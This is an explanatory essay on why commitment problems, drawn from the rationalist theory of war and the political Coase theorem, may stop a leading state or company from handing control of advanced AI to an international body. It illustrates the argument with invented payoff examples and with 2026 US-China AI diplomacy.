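# Commitment problems that deter a leading actor from relinquishing control of advanced AI

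## What would it mean for a leader to give up control of advanced AI?

Advanced AI here means AI systems at or beyond the current frontier whose control could shift power among states or firms. One way to govern such systems is a handoff, in which the actor with the most capable AI (the leader) passes control of them to a wider body (the receiving body). The receiving body could be a national government, a group of companies or states working together, or an international organisation. The states or firms behind the leader are the laggards.

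Handing over control of advanced AI could leave everybody better off. It could end a race in which each side spends heavily and cuts corners on safety, and it could prevent one government or company from dictating terms to those that have fallen behind. The leader may still refuse, because its safety and its share of the benefits would then depend on promises by the technology's new holders, and nobody can bind them or their successors to keep those promises. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and they use the same idea to explain why states sometimes fight wars when a settlement would have left both better off.

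### What control consists of

Control of an AI system has at least four parts: the model weights, the computing hardware, the staff with their know-how, and the legal right to decide on training and use. A handoff can transfer some of these without the others.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They are stored in a very large file that is easy to copy, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model or train it further. A leader that sends its weights to an international body still has them unless it deletes its own copies, and outsiders have no sure way to check that it did. A leader that regrets the transfer also cannot count on getting every copy back.

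Hardware, by contrast, can change hands, because a chip sits in one place and does a limited amount of work at a time. It also sits on some state's territory, where that state's police can physically reach it. But a chip's user need not be its owner, because customers can rent computing power from data centres abroad. American export policy already reflects this. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) notes that the new limits cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power.

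Know-how is the hardest part of control to transfer by order. Training a frontier model takes people who have learned, often through failure, which small choices matter, and they never write all of it down. A government that can order a company to surrender its files still can't make engineers forget what they know, and it will struggle to make them work well for a new employer they dislike. A leader that gives up its weights and chips but keeps its people might rebuild within a few years. That gives the leader less to fear from the handoff, but it also makes the handoff less reassuring to others.

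The legal right to decide covers what developers may train and who may use or copy the result. A statute, contract or treaty can transfer this right overnight without moving any files, chips or engineers, but the right is useful to its new holder only to the extent that they can enforce it.

Two arrangements that are both called "international control" can differ greatly in how easily the leader can reverse them. Suppose a treaty gives an international body the final say over models that still run in the leader's data centres under the leader's staff. The leader can take control back by ignoring the treaty. Now suppose the body holds the only copies of the weights, on its own chips in a neutral country, with its own engineers. The leader can't easily reverse that, so the laggards have much more reason to believe in it, but most features that would reassure one side would worry the other.

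### Company to state, state to world, project to consortium

A company can hand control to its own government through a sale, through nationalisation or by accepting rules that let officials decide what it trains. The government already has courts, police and tax collectors, so it may be able to take control without the company's agreement. But in a country with independent courts, owners who lose their property can sue for compensation and have a fair chance of getting it.

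The commitment problem is most severe when a state hands control to an international body, because the state can't turn to a court with its own police force. If the other members later vote to cut the former leader out, it can complain, withdraw or fight.

A single project can also merge into a consortium. The leader becomes one partner among several, perhaps with the largest vote, and probably keeps most of its staff and hardware. But it loses exclusivity, because engineers from the other partners learn how to build the models and will still know how if the consortium breaks up.

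These transfers can happen in sequence. A company might pass its models to its government, which might later pass them to an international body. A government with an army would have to agree to the second transfer, and it may think it has more to lose than the company's shareholders did.

### Why a deal that everyone prefers can fail

Suppose the seller of a used bicycle would accept any price above £200 and the buyer would pay up to £300. Any price between the two leaves both better off than no sale. These prices form the bargaining range, which is the set of agreements that every side prefers to no agreement.

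Suppose a seller wants a stranger to pay for a bicycle before it is shipped. They will never deal with each other again, and no court will bother with a sum this small. Once paid, the seller could keep both the money and the bicycle, so the buyer won't pay first. The seller won't ship first for the same reason. This is a commitment problem because the sale fails when one side would later have a reason to break the deal and nothing could stop it, even if nobody has lied and both agree on what the bicycle is worth. Online marketplaces get around it by holding the payment until the goods arrive.

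The same reasoning applies to AI, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100. If the two sides race to the end, the leader expects to get 70 and the laggards 30, but each side loses 10 to duplicated spending, accidents and sabotage. Racing is therefore worth 60 to the leader and 20 to the laggards. Any peaceful division that gives the leader between 60 and 80 is better for both, and the width of that range, 20, equals the total value the race would destroy.

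Suppose the leader and the other members agree that the leader will get a payoff of 70 in return for handing over control. A year later the receiving body has the models, and the former leader could get perhaps 25 if relations broke down. The other members now have a reason to offer it 30 instead of the promised 70, and it would have to accept. A leader that expects this will keep control, because it can get 60 by racing. The formal model of shifting power covers how large the change in power must be to prevent a deal.

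The laggards face a similar commitment problem. If they wait, the lead may grow into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and to keep doing so. The leader can promise now to share the benefits later, but by then no one could punish it for breaking the promise. Because the leader fears giving up control and the laggards fear letting it keep control, each side wants the other to act first.

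American officials have described the stakes in a way that feeds both fears. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). President Trump told reporters the same month that "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). This belief will make a leader very reluctant to give up control and make waiting seem too risky to a laggard. Experts dispute how large the American lead is and whether it could become decisive.

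The two countries have something to bargain over. Analysts told ABC News that AI that escaped human control and AI-assisted terrorist attacks would endanger both, though they disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is. They still thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, attributed this to the value both governments place on AI for global competition.

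### Where things stood in late 2026

At the start of December 2026, private companies held the frontier models, and no state had agreed to hand such models to an international body. But the companies, and then the American and Chinese governments, had taken several smaller steps that autumn.

In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown of AI development. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, scaled back development there and wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) refers to commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others. These companies chose to slow their own work without giving outsiders a vote, chips or copies of model weights, and they can choose to speed up again. According to ABC News, Amodei also warned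 that holding back might eventually let Chinese companies pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk".

Amodei also argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. He points out that AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code four years earlier but now write most of the code at the big AI companies. If he is right about the pace, governments would have little time to negotiate a handoff, and the lead they were bargaining over would keep changing during the talks.

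American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of a round of trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Expectations were low for the Washington summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping later that month. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China did too. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A leader considering whether to hand over control would have the same fear of losing its lead, and here that fear arose over much milder measures.

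The summit produced two agreements on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government's statement continued to call it AI (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

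Some observers likened the U.S.-China channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Seven weeks later, the public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though some experts cited there thought that working-level contact could stop problems from escalating. That assessment seems fair, because a hotline lets one government warn another about a model but doesn't change who controls the model.

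In a New York speech before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent set a slightly more ambitious goal. The Straits Times reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) notes that the plan contained no commitment to slow development. Sharing test methods passes on a little know-how about checking models, but it gives the recipient no say over what the other side builds.

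Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that both favoured at least some minimal guardrails on AI but had not discussed what "minimal" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and to keep AI under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches.

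The most specific result came out the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This is at least a limit on use, and the right to decide on use is part of control. But each government would apply the limit to itself, and neither has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In the same interview, AsiaOne reports, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

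## When does a shift in power make a deal impossible?

Bessent sees the American lead as a defence, and a state that thinks this way will be slow to do anything that weakens it. Political scientists' theory of war describes fairly exactly when the fear of becoming weaker prevents a deal that both sides would like.

### The puzzle of costly wars

Both sides know before a war that fighting will lose them lives and money. They would do better to avoid these losses by agreeing at once on whatever division of land or influence the war would produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what prevents them from reaching such an agreement.

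Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost the two sides cA and cB. On average, war is then worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B, so A will accept any share above p − cA, and B will let A have any share below p + cB. As in the AI race example, the width of this bargaining range is the sum of the two costs, so some deal exists whenever war costs either side anything and neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake. If p is 0.8 and each side's cost is 0.1, both prefer peace as long as A gets between 0.7 and 0.9.

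This undercuts some popular explanations of war. People often say that states fight because no world government stops them, or because the attacker expected to gain more than the war would cost. Both may be true, but neither explains why the two sides didn't settle. Fearon finds three explanations that could:

- **Private information.** Leaders know more than their rivals about their own strength and resolve, and they can gain by bluffing, so a rival may offer too little.
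- **Commitment problems.** One side will later have a reason to break the deal, as in the bicycle sale.
- **Indivisible stakes.** Some prizes may not allow a compromise, such as the question of which prince sits on the Spanish throne.

Fearon doubts that indivisible stakes explain war, since states can usually add a side payment, take turns or draw lots. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), goes further and argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. If two states want an island that neither will share, and one has a 60% chance of winning it in a war, both would do better on average by drawing lots with the same odds instead of fighting. But the loser of the draw can still go to war. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves two firms the cost of a lawsuit only if the losing firm can't go to court anyway. Control of a frontier AI model may also seem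 indivisible. If Powell is right, that alone wouldn't rule out a deal, and the harder question would be whether the actor left without control could count on whatever it got in return.

### A model with two periods

A commitment problem needs at least two periods, because one side has to make a promise now and keep it later. Suppose two sides, A and B, divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. A would win a fight today with probability pH, but tomorrow its chance falls to pL. A fight on either day reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB, and the winner takes everything from that day on. The sides can agree on how to divide today's prize, but they cannot bind themselves to a division of tomorrow's.

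If B fights tomorrow, it can expect 1 − pL − cB. B won't settle for less, so A can't get more than pL + cB tomorrow, whatever B promised today. Today B can give A at most the whole prize, which is worth 1. A can therefore get at most 1 + pL + cB from peace over the two days.

If A fights today, it has a chance pH of winning both prizes and it pays cA, so it expects 2pH − cA. It will turn down every credible offer when this is larger than the best possible peace:

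2pH − cA > 1 + pL + cB

Moving the terms around gives the usual form of the condition:

2pH − pL − (cA + cB) > 1

Now let A have a 0.9 chance of winning today, and let fighting cost each side 0.1.

| A's chance of winning tomorrow | A's payoff from fighting today | Best credible peace for A | Left side of the condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | No deal |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 | A deal exists |

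With these costs, the deal disappears once A's chance tomorrow drops below 0.6.

In the failing case, there is a division that both sides would prefer to a fight. If A took 0.9 of the prize on each day, it would get 1.8 in total, against 1.7 from fighting, and B would get 0.2, against the 0.1 it can expect from a fight today. But tomorrow B would get only 0.1 from the deal when it could get 0.7 by force, so it would demand a new division, and A knows this today.

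Even in the table's successful case, where a deal is possible, it may depend on who sets the terms after the shift. A needs at least 0.7 tomorrow to make peace worthwhile, and tomorrow's bargaining range runs from 0.6 to 0.8. If B can dictate terms within that range, A gets 0.6, for a total of 1.6, and would rather have fought.

The two-period model also makes today's prize half of everything at stake, which lets B pay A a great deal up front. If the later period is worth N times as much as today's, the condition becomes:

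(1 + N)pH − N × pL − (cA + cB) > 1

With N = 3, even a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 makes a deal impossible, because the left side is 1.3. B can still offer only today's prize, but A has more to lose later.

Fearon's own model runs forever, and the rising side always sets the terms. Write r1 and r2 for the rising side's chances of winning now and later, c for the declining side's cost of war, and δ for the weight that both give to the next period compared with the present one. The declining side attacks when:

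δ × r2 − r1 > c(1 − δ)²

If δ is 0.9 and c is 0.1, the right-hand side is only 0.001, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 is enough for war. That threshold looks too low, partly because Fearon assumes the sides suffer the war's losses once but enjoy the winnings forever.

### Fear of a bad peace

In this model, A attacks because, as Fearon puts it, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" after its rival has grown stronger. A need not expect B to attack later, and B may never need to, since A will give way once it is weak. Fearon's example is the war over Kuwait in 1991. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to have strong leverage over the United States, which depended on that oil.

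Each side in the model also knows exactly what the other wants, and knows that the other would like to avoid the losses a fight would bring. A distrusts B's promise because of the position B will be in later. That reason for distrust would remain even if the leaders knew each other better or B proved its good intentions today.

A also has a commitment problem. If A could commit now to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, B would gain no leverage from growing stronger, and A would have no need to attack now. But that commitment wouldn't be credible, because B can see that a weakened A will prefer a poor settlement to a losing war.

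Fearon illustrates the argument with Germany in 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, mostly because a stronger Russia could press harder in the Balkans and so endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but once it was stronger, it would have been tempted to pursue a more aggressive policy, and Austria would have had to accept it. Because the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, Fearon concludes that the fear of decline made them much more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself. This conclusion is weaker than the model's and probably more realistic.

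### How large and how fast?

Powell proved a more general version of the result in 2004 and applied it to war two years later. It holds when the parties can't commit to future divisions, each can use some kind of power to secure a share, using that power wastes part of what they are dividing, and the balance of power changes over time. Under these conditions, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus.

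Powell measures the shift by how much more the rising side could secure by force in the next period than it can now. The surplus is the total minus what each side could secure by force today. In the failing example, B could secure 0.1 by fighting today and 0.7 by fighting tomorrow, a shift of 0.6. The two prizes are worth 2 together, so subtracting B's 0.1 and the other side's 1.7 leaves a surplus of 0.2. In the successful example, the shift is only 0.1. For the two-period model, Powell's condition is the same inequality as the one derived above.

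The condition also covers situations that don't look like a gradual decline, such as a large military advantage from striking first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Suppose a state would win with probability 0.7 if it attacked first but only 0.4 if its rival did, and war would cost each side 0.1. The state needs at least 0.6 of the prize to refrain from attacking, but its rival will concede no more than 0.5. Powell interprets this as another shift in power, since a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first.

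Powell describes one route to war that requires no shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may come to prefer one expensive attempt to remove the threat. President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that if the United States had to keep paying indefinitely to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, the cost might drive it to war or to some form of dictatorship.

Powell's later survey, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, leaves open how much shifting power matters. One reason it gives to take commitment problems seriously is that a quarter of civil wars last a decade or more. Private information can't easily explain why they go on, because after a few years of fighting both sides should know each other's strength well. But Powell also admits that a shift large enough to meet the condition, one larger than the whole surplus, may seem implausible, because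 a state that sees its power declining can spend more on arms. The best statistical evidence he cites comes from American state politics. Parties that expect to lose the legislature but keep the governorship tend to give the governor a veto over individual spending items, which makes their policies harder to undo. Powell says this evidence has limited relevance where institutions are weak.

His doubt applies less to a handoff. Economic growth changes the balance of power between states over decades, which gives them time to respond. A handoff would move power on a chosen date, and if it included the leader's models, chips and staff, the shift could be about as large and fast as the theory requires.

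### When the prize is itself a source of power

In a handoff, the bargain itself shifts power, because the leader gives up what makes it strong, whereas in the two-period model power shifts for reasons outside the bargain. States face the same difficulty when they bargain over strategic territory. Before the Winter War of 1939, Stalin wanted tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Fearon suggests that Stalin's inability to commit to restraint may have helped bring about a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

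In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) finds that states can sometimes make concessions that shift future bargaining power without going to war. In his model, two states divide territory in each period, and a state's chance of winning a war depends on how much it held in the previous period. One state announces a new border, and the other accepts it or fights. If a little more land always brings only a little more power, the two never fight. The state making the demands takes a slice of land too small to be worth a war, and later it takes another.

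For example, suppose a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the land, a war would cost the threatened state as much as one year's income from all the territory, and each year counts for 90% as much as the year before. The demanding state can then take 1% of the total territory every year. Starting from an even split, it takes all of its neighbour's land in about fifty years without a war. If land had no effect on power, it could take 10% at once, but then it would have to stop. Economists would call the fifty-year outcome efficient because nothing is wasted on fighting, but it would hardly reassure a leader considering a handoff.

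How far one state can go on taking territory from another in small steps depends on how much each gain adds to its power. When small gains greatly improve a state's chances of winning a war, the side that starts out larger keeps growing until the other has almost nothing. When extra territory adds little, almost any starting point leads to a stable and roughly equal division. A small transfer of control over AI could therefore lead to a stable division or to a series of further transfers, depending on how much a slightly larger share of chips or a slightly better model improves its holder's chances.

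War becomes possible again in Fearon's model when power shifts in jumps. He imagines two capitals with a river halfway between them. An army that crosses the river can quickly conquer the other side. A state that is unhappy with the river as a border can't credibly promise to stop just beyond it, so its neighbour may fight rather than give up the first mile. In his model, a jump of any size can cause a war if the states care enough about the future. Powell shows that this result depends on treating the damage from war as a one-time loss. If war instead destroys a fraction d of all future benefits, the jump in the chance of winning must be at least d/(1 − d) to cause a war. For example, if war would destroy a fifth of those benefits, the jump must be at least 0.25.

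A leader can transfer chips a few thousand at a time, and each batch changes the balance of power only a little. Model weights are closer to Fearon's river, because half a file is of little use and the recipient gets the whole gain at once, when the copy is complete.

The jumps lead to war in Fearon's model only if one side is unhappy enough to prefer fighting to the existing division. Otherwise the division stays the same. In his version with indivisible pieces of territory, two evenly matched states keep their existing border because neither will concede the smallest piece and neither wants to attack. After a failed handoff, the leader could similarly keep control for a long time while the laggards complain.

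### Can the two sides bargain over the shift itself?

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, objects that the standard model leaves out an obvious solution. If A fears B's future strength, B can give some of it up today. Fearon had mentioned this possibility in 1995, pointing to the old European custom by which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. Chadefaux takes a two-period model much like the one above, lets the sides bargain over military resources as well as the prize, and proves that they never fight, however large or fast the expected shift.

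In the earlier example, A's chance of winning was about to fall from 0.9 to 0.2. Suppose B gives up enough strength today to keep A's chance tomorrow at 0.7. A deal is then possible in which B gets nothing today and between 0.2 and 0.3 tomorrow, which is better than the 0.1 it could expect from a war today. B no longer has to promise restraint, because it has given up the strength it would need to demand more.

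States have agreed to limit the sources of their military power. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets at a time when Britain was worried about the growth of the American navy. Chadefaux counts 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones among those destroyed. In 1951, the European Coal and Steel Community put French and West German production of coal and steel, both needed for war, under a common authority. The authority couldn't physically force either country to comply, but it could issue fines, and its monitoring would have given early warning of a breach. West Germany had less to give up than a leader in AI would, though, because it had lost a war and was still under occupation. Chadefaux suspects, probably rightly, that there are many more cases that historians can't see, because states often hold back from a build-up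 that would alarm their neighbours.

According to Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Debs and Monteiro find that if everyone can see a state investing in weapons that will take time to arrive, the threat of attack deters it from investing at all. Preventive war therefore requires some uncertainty about whether a shift is coming. This supports the idea that a failed handoff would usually look like inaction, because the leader knows that the transfer would weaken it and can prevent the shift by refusing.

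Chadefaux's theorem rests on conditions that he sets out himself, and AI strains most of them:

- **The sides must be able to transfer strength.** Chadefaux names knowledge, training and experience as exceptions, but he plays them down for armies because skill needs tanks and land to work with. The same defence partly works for AI, since engineers need chips.
- **Strength must come in small enough amounts.** He accepts that a state's first nuclear weapon may be too big a jump to balance exactly. A full copy of a frontier model raises the same difficulty.
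- **Giving up strength must not cost too much in other ways.** In the basic model, weapons add nothing to a state's welfare. When the same asset brings both wealth and power, the sides can still go to war if they put different weights on the future. Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economic growth merely to reassure its neighbours, and AI is valuable for growth as well as for war.
- **No outsider must gain too much from the concession.** A state that disarms to calm one rival also weakens itself against every other. A leader that shares control with its partners has to think about states that stay outside the arrangement.
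- **Governments must be able to make the concession at home and keep to it.** After the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi signed a further naval agreement in 1930, which many on the right regarded as treason, someone tried to assassinate him. A new leader may also undo what an old one agreed.

A large shift in power does not by itself rule out a deal, because the sides may be able to make the shift smaller. To do so, they need a source of strength that they can divide finely and transfer reliably, at a loss that the side giving it up can accept.

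### Both sides can be the one in decline

The theory applies to advanced AI in two ways, with the roles reversed in the second. Here, winning can mean getting one's preferred terms if talks break down, as well as winning a war.

If no one transfers control of advanced AI, the laggards are the declining side. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to this case and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. If the leader does transfer control, it becomes the declining side, and the members of the receiving body become stronger.

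Unlike A, which has to start a fight to avoid its decline, the leader only has to keep what it has. For the leader, the costs in the model are mainly those of continuing the race. If it thinks these costs are small, it would accept only a narrow range of deals. It may also expect its lead to grow, which would make refusing worth more to it than if today's balance of power were to last.

In an invented example, the leader has a 0.6 chance of getting its way today and the laggards have a 0.4 chance, with costs of 0.1 each. The laggards' chance will fall to 0.1 without a transfer, and the leader's will fall to 0.2 with a complete one. If the future is worth only as much as the present, the left side of the condition is 0.5 for the laggards and 0.8 for the leader, so a deal is possible either way. But the future could be worth more, because most of the benefits of advanced AI may lie there and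 one side might reach lock-in, the point after which nobody can take its position away. If the future is worth nine times as much as the present, the figures rise to 2.9 and 4.0, and no deal is acceptable to the laggards without a transfer or to the leader with a complete one.

With the same numbers, the two sides can make a deal if the leader's later chance of getting its way is between about 0.53 and 0.69. Below that range the leader would rather keep racing, and above it the laggards would rather act now. The range is close to today's balance of 0.6, so an acceptable transfer would have to offset the growth of the lead but do little more than that.

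## Why can the receiving body not promise to protect the actor that handed over control?

When a leader hands over its AI, it loses its main way of punishing the new holders for a broken promise. Before the handoff, it can threaten to quit the talks and go on alone, which would badly hurt the laggards. Afterwards, that threat is weak because the receiving body has the best models.

### Why holders of power turn down gains

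The Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, holds that people who can bargain freely will settle on whatever creates the most value, regardless of who starts with the legal rights. If a factory's smoke costs the laundry next door £500 a month and a filter costs £200, the factory will fit one, either because the law makes it or because the laundry pays it to. A political version of the theorem holds that people in power should accept any change that increases total value, because the winners can compensate them.

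Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, explained why this kind of bargain fails in politics in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). The laundry can safely pay the factory because a court will enforce their contract, but no court can enforce a contract against whoever controls the state. If a dictator gains 10 a year from ruling and costs the citizens 15, they would happily pay 12 a year for the dictator to resign, but, as in the bicycle sale, neither side can safely go first.

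Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, used this idea to explain why some governments block new technology. The usual explanation was that businesses resist inventions that would ruin them. But a group strong enough to block an invention should also be strong enough to let it in and tax the proceeds. In their model, a monopolist who also runs the government faces a rival with better technology. It can pay C to keep the rival out. It then stays in power with probability q, against a lower probability s if it lets the rival in. Holding power brings in T from taxing citizens. The monopoly earns a profit of M, and a ruler who admits the rival can tax it for R. Blocking pays when:

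(q − s)T + M − sR > C

Suppose T is 100, M is 20, R is 40 and C is 5. If the ruler is sure to stay in power whether or not it admits the rival, the left side is −20, so the ruler admits the rival and taxes it. If admitting the rival cuts the ruler's chance of staying in power from 0.9 to 0.6, the left side is 26, so the ruler blocks the rival.

By the same logic, a leader in AI need not object to other states running its models, as long as it still decides how to divide the proceeds. If it can no longer decide that, the gain is worthless to it. Unlike the monopolist, which only risks losing power, a leader that agrees to a handoff gives it up deliberately.

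Acemoglu and Robinson apply the model to nineteenth-century landowners, who stood to lose from industry because it raised wages and lowered rents. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of railway and Germany had 5,856, but the Russian empire had only 501 and the Habsburg empire 1,357. British landowners could rely on the House of Lords to protect them until after 1906, and their German counterparts formed an alliance with the industrialists. Neither group tried to stop industrialisation, but the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary did because they thought it would bring revolution. Their fear had some basis, since Russia industrialised after losing the Crimean War, and the unrest that followed in its cities culminated in the revolution of 1905. Evidence from four countries can't prove the theory, and Acemoglu and Robinson call their explanation speculative. Britain was also much richer than Russia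 and would probably have built more railways anyway.

Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas tested the political Coase theorem in a laboratory and report in *The Political Coase Theorem* that players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if they had to redistribute power to use them. This is encouraging for a handoff, but the experimenter enforces commitments in a laboratory, and states have no such enforcer.

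### A gain of 30 that nobody collects

A new example with invented numbers shows how much can be lost. Without a handoff, advanced AI is worth 100 in total after subtracting the costs of the race, and the leader gets 70. A handoff raises the total to 130, but afterwards the leader can enforce a share of only 40, even by using all the pressure it still has.

| Outcome | Leader | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
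| No handoff | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Handoff, members keep a promise of 80 | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| Handoff, members break the promise | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Handoff, members pay 45 in advance and nothing more than the leader can enforce | 85 | 45 | 130 |

Everyone prefers the second row to the first. But once the members have control, they can gain another 40 by moving to the third row. The leader expects this and refuses to hand over control, so the extra 30 is lost.

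The leader might accept the deal without fully trusting the members. If it expects 80 when they keep their word and 40 when they don't, it will accept as long as it thinks they are at least 75% likely to keep it. The members could also promise more. If they promise 100, the most they can offer without ending up worse off, the leader needs only a 50% chance. But they would then gain 60 rather than 40 by breaking their word, so the leader has less reason to believe them.

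The deal could still work if the members made the leader a payment they couldn't take back. The leader needs at least 30 on top of the 40 it can enforce. The others would have 90 after the handoff and only 30 without it, so they can afford to pay up to 60. Any payment between 30 and 60 works, though the members would have to fund it before the handoff has produced any of the extra value.

The more the former leader can enforce, the smaller the payment it needs. If it could enforce 60 instead of 40, a payment of 10 would be enough, and at 70 it would need no payment.

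### How the body could turn on the former leader

A majority could outvote the former leader. If the leader held a fifth of the votes, the other members could spend the proceeds on themselves without breaking any rules. A veto or a guaranteed share of votes would help, but the balance of votes may shift. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, considers how this might happen after AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Populations could then grow very quickly, perhaps by adding digital citizens, and under one person, one vote, the country that grew fastest could seize control. Forethought therefore prefers fixed votes, but concedes that these could become very disproportionate over time. Members with too few votes for their size would then press for a change.

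New members can have the same effect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty whose governing council would start with only the United States and China and could later add other states with significant power or leverage over AI. Neither founder could outvote the other on a council of two, but if a third state joined and the council decided by majority, any two members could outvote the third. Each founder would therefore want to know whose side a candidate would likely take, and a candidate could demand favours from both.

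The members may also reinterpret the charter without changing its text. A charter might promise the former leader "fair access" to the body's best model. Ten years later, the board could decide that the best model is too dangerous to share, or that fair access means access in proportion to population. Either reading might be reasonable. Nobody can write rules now for every situation that advanced AI will create, so somebody must interpret them, and whoever does will have considerable power over what the former leader receives.

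American officials have voiced a similar worry about institutions that gradually extend their powers. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. He had already rejected global governance in February, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that Trump also told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI.

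But these officials also have a simpler reason to refuse. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Trump said of China a few days later, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). A government that thinks this way might refuse to hand over control even if the promise to protect it were unbreakable.

One member could also seize the whole project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes placing half the data centres in the United States, the former leader. It would give the leaders of all the founding states access to kill switches in case the Americans take over the data centres once AGI exists. If the chips were in another country, the United States would fear the same of that country's government.

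The body's own staff might take control of it too. Forethought warns that the head of a private AGI project could outwit the board, collude with it or start ignoring it. The director of an international body could try the same with a board that meets less often and whose members distrust each other.

Forethought still thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely than a single democracy to turn authoritarian. Each member fears the others and will demand checks on their power, and few democratic leaders want to be dictators. This could benefit the former leader, because a member that helps strip it of its share sets a precedent that others may later use against that member. This shared risk is probably the former leader's best protection inside the body, and it lasts as long as the members need one another.

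Advanced AI could make the receiving body and its members need one another less. An international organisation normally relies on its members for money, staff and soldiers, so it has to be careful with the large ones. A body whose AI could earn money, do research and run weapons would depend on them much less. The founders could try to prevent this by training the AI to respect the members' sovereignty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which looks at how the United States could reassure other countries about its own AI, suggests writing such principles into the document that sets out how a model should behave. It also notes that existing training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour, and that countries still lack good ways to prove to each other what their AI systems will do. Even if the training worked, a board with the power to rewrite the document could remove the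 principle. AI "treaty bots" that enforce agreements, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses, might one day fill the role of the missing court.

### What the former leader keeps

A state that hands over its AI still has its army, its land and its people. These determine how much it can enforce afterwards.

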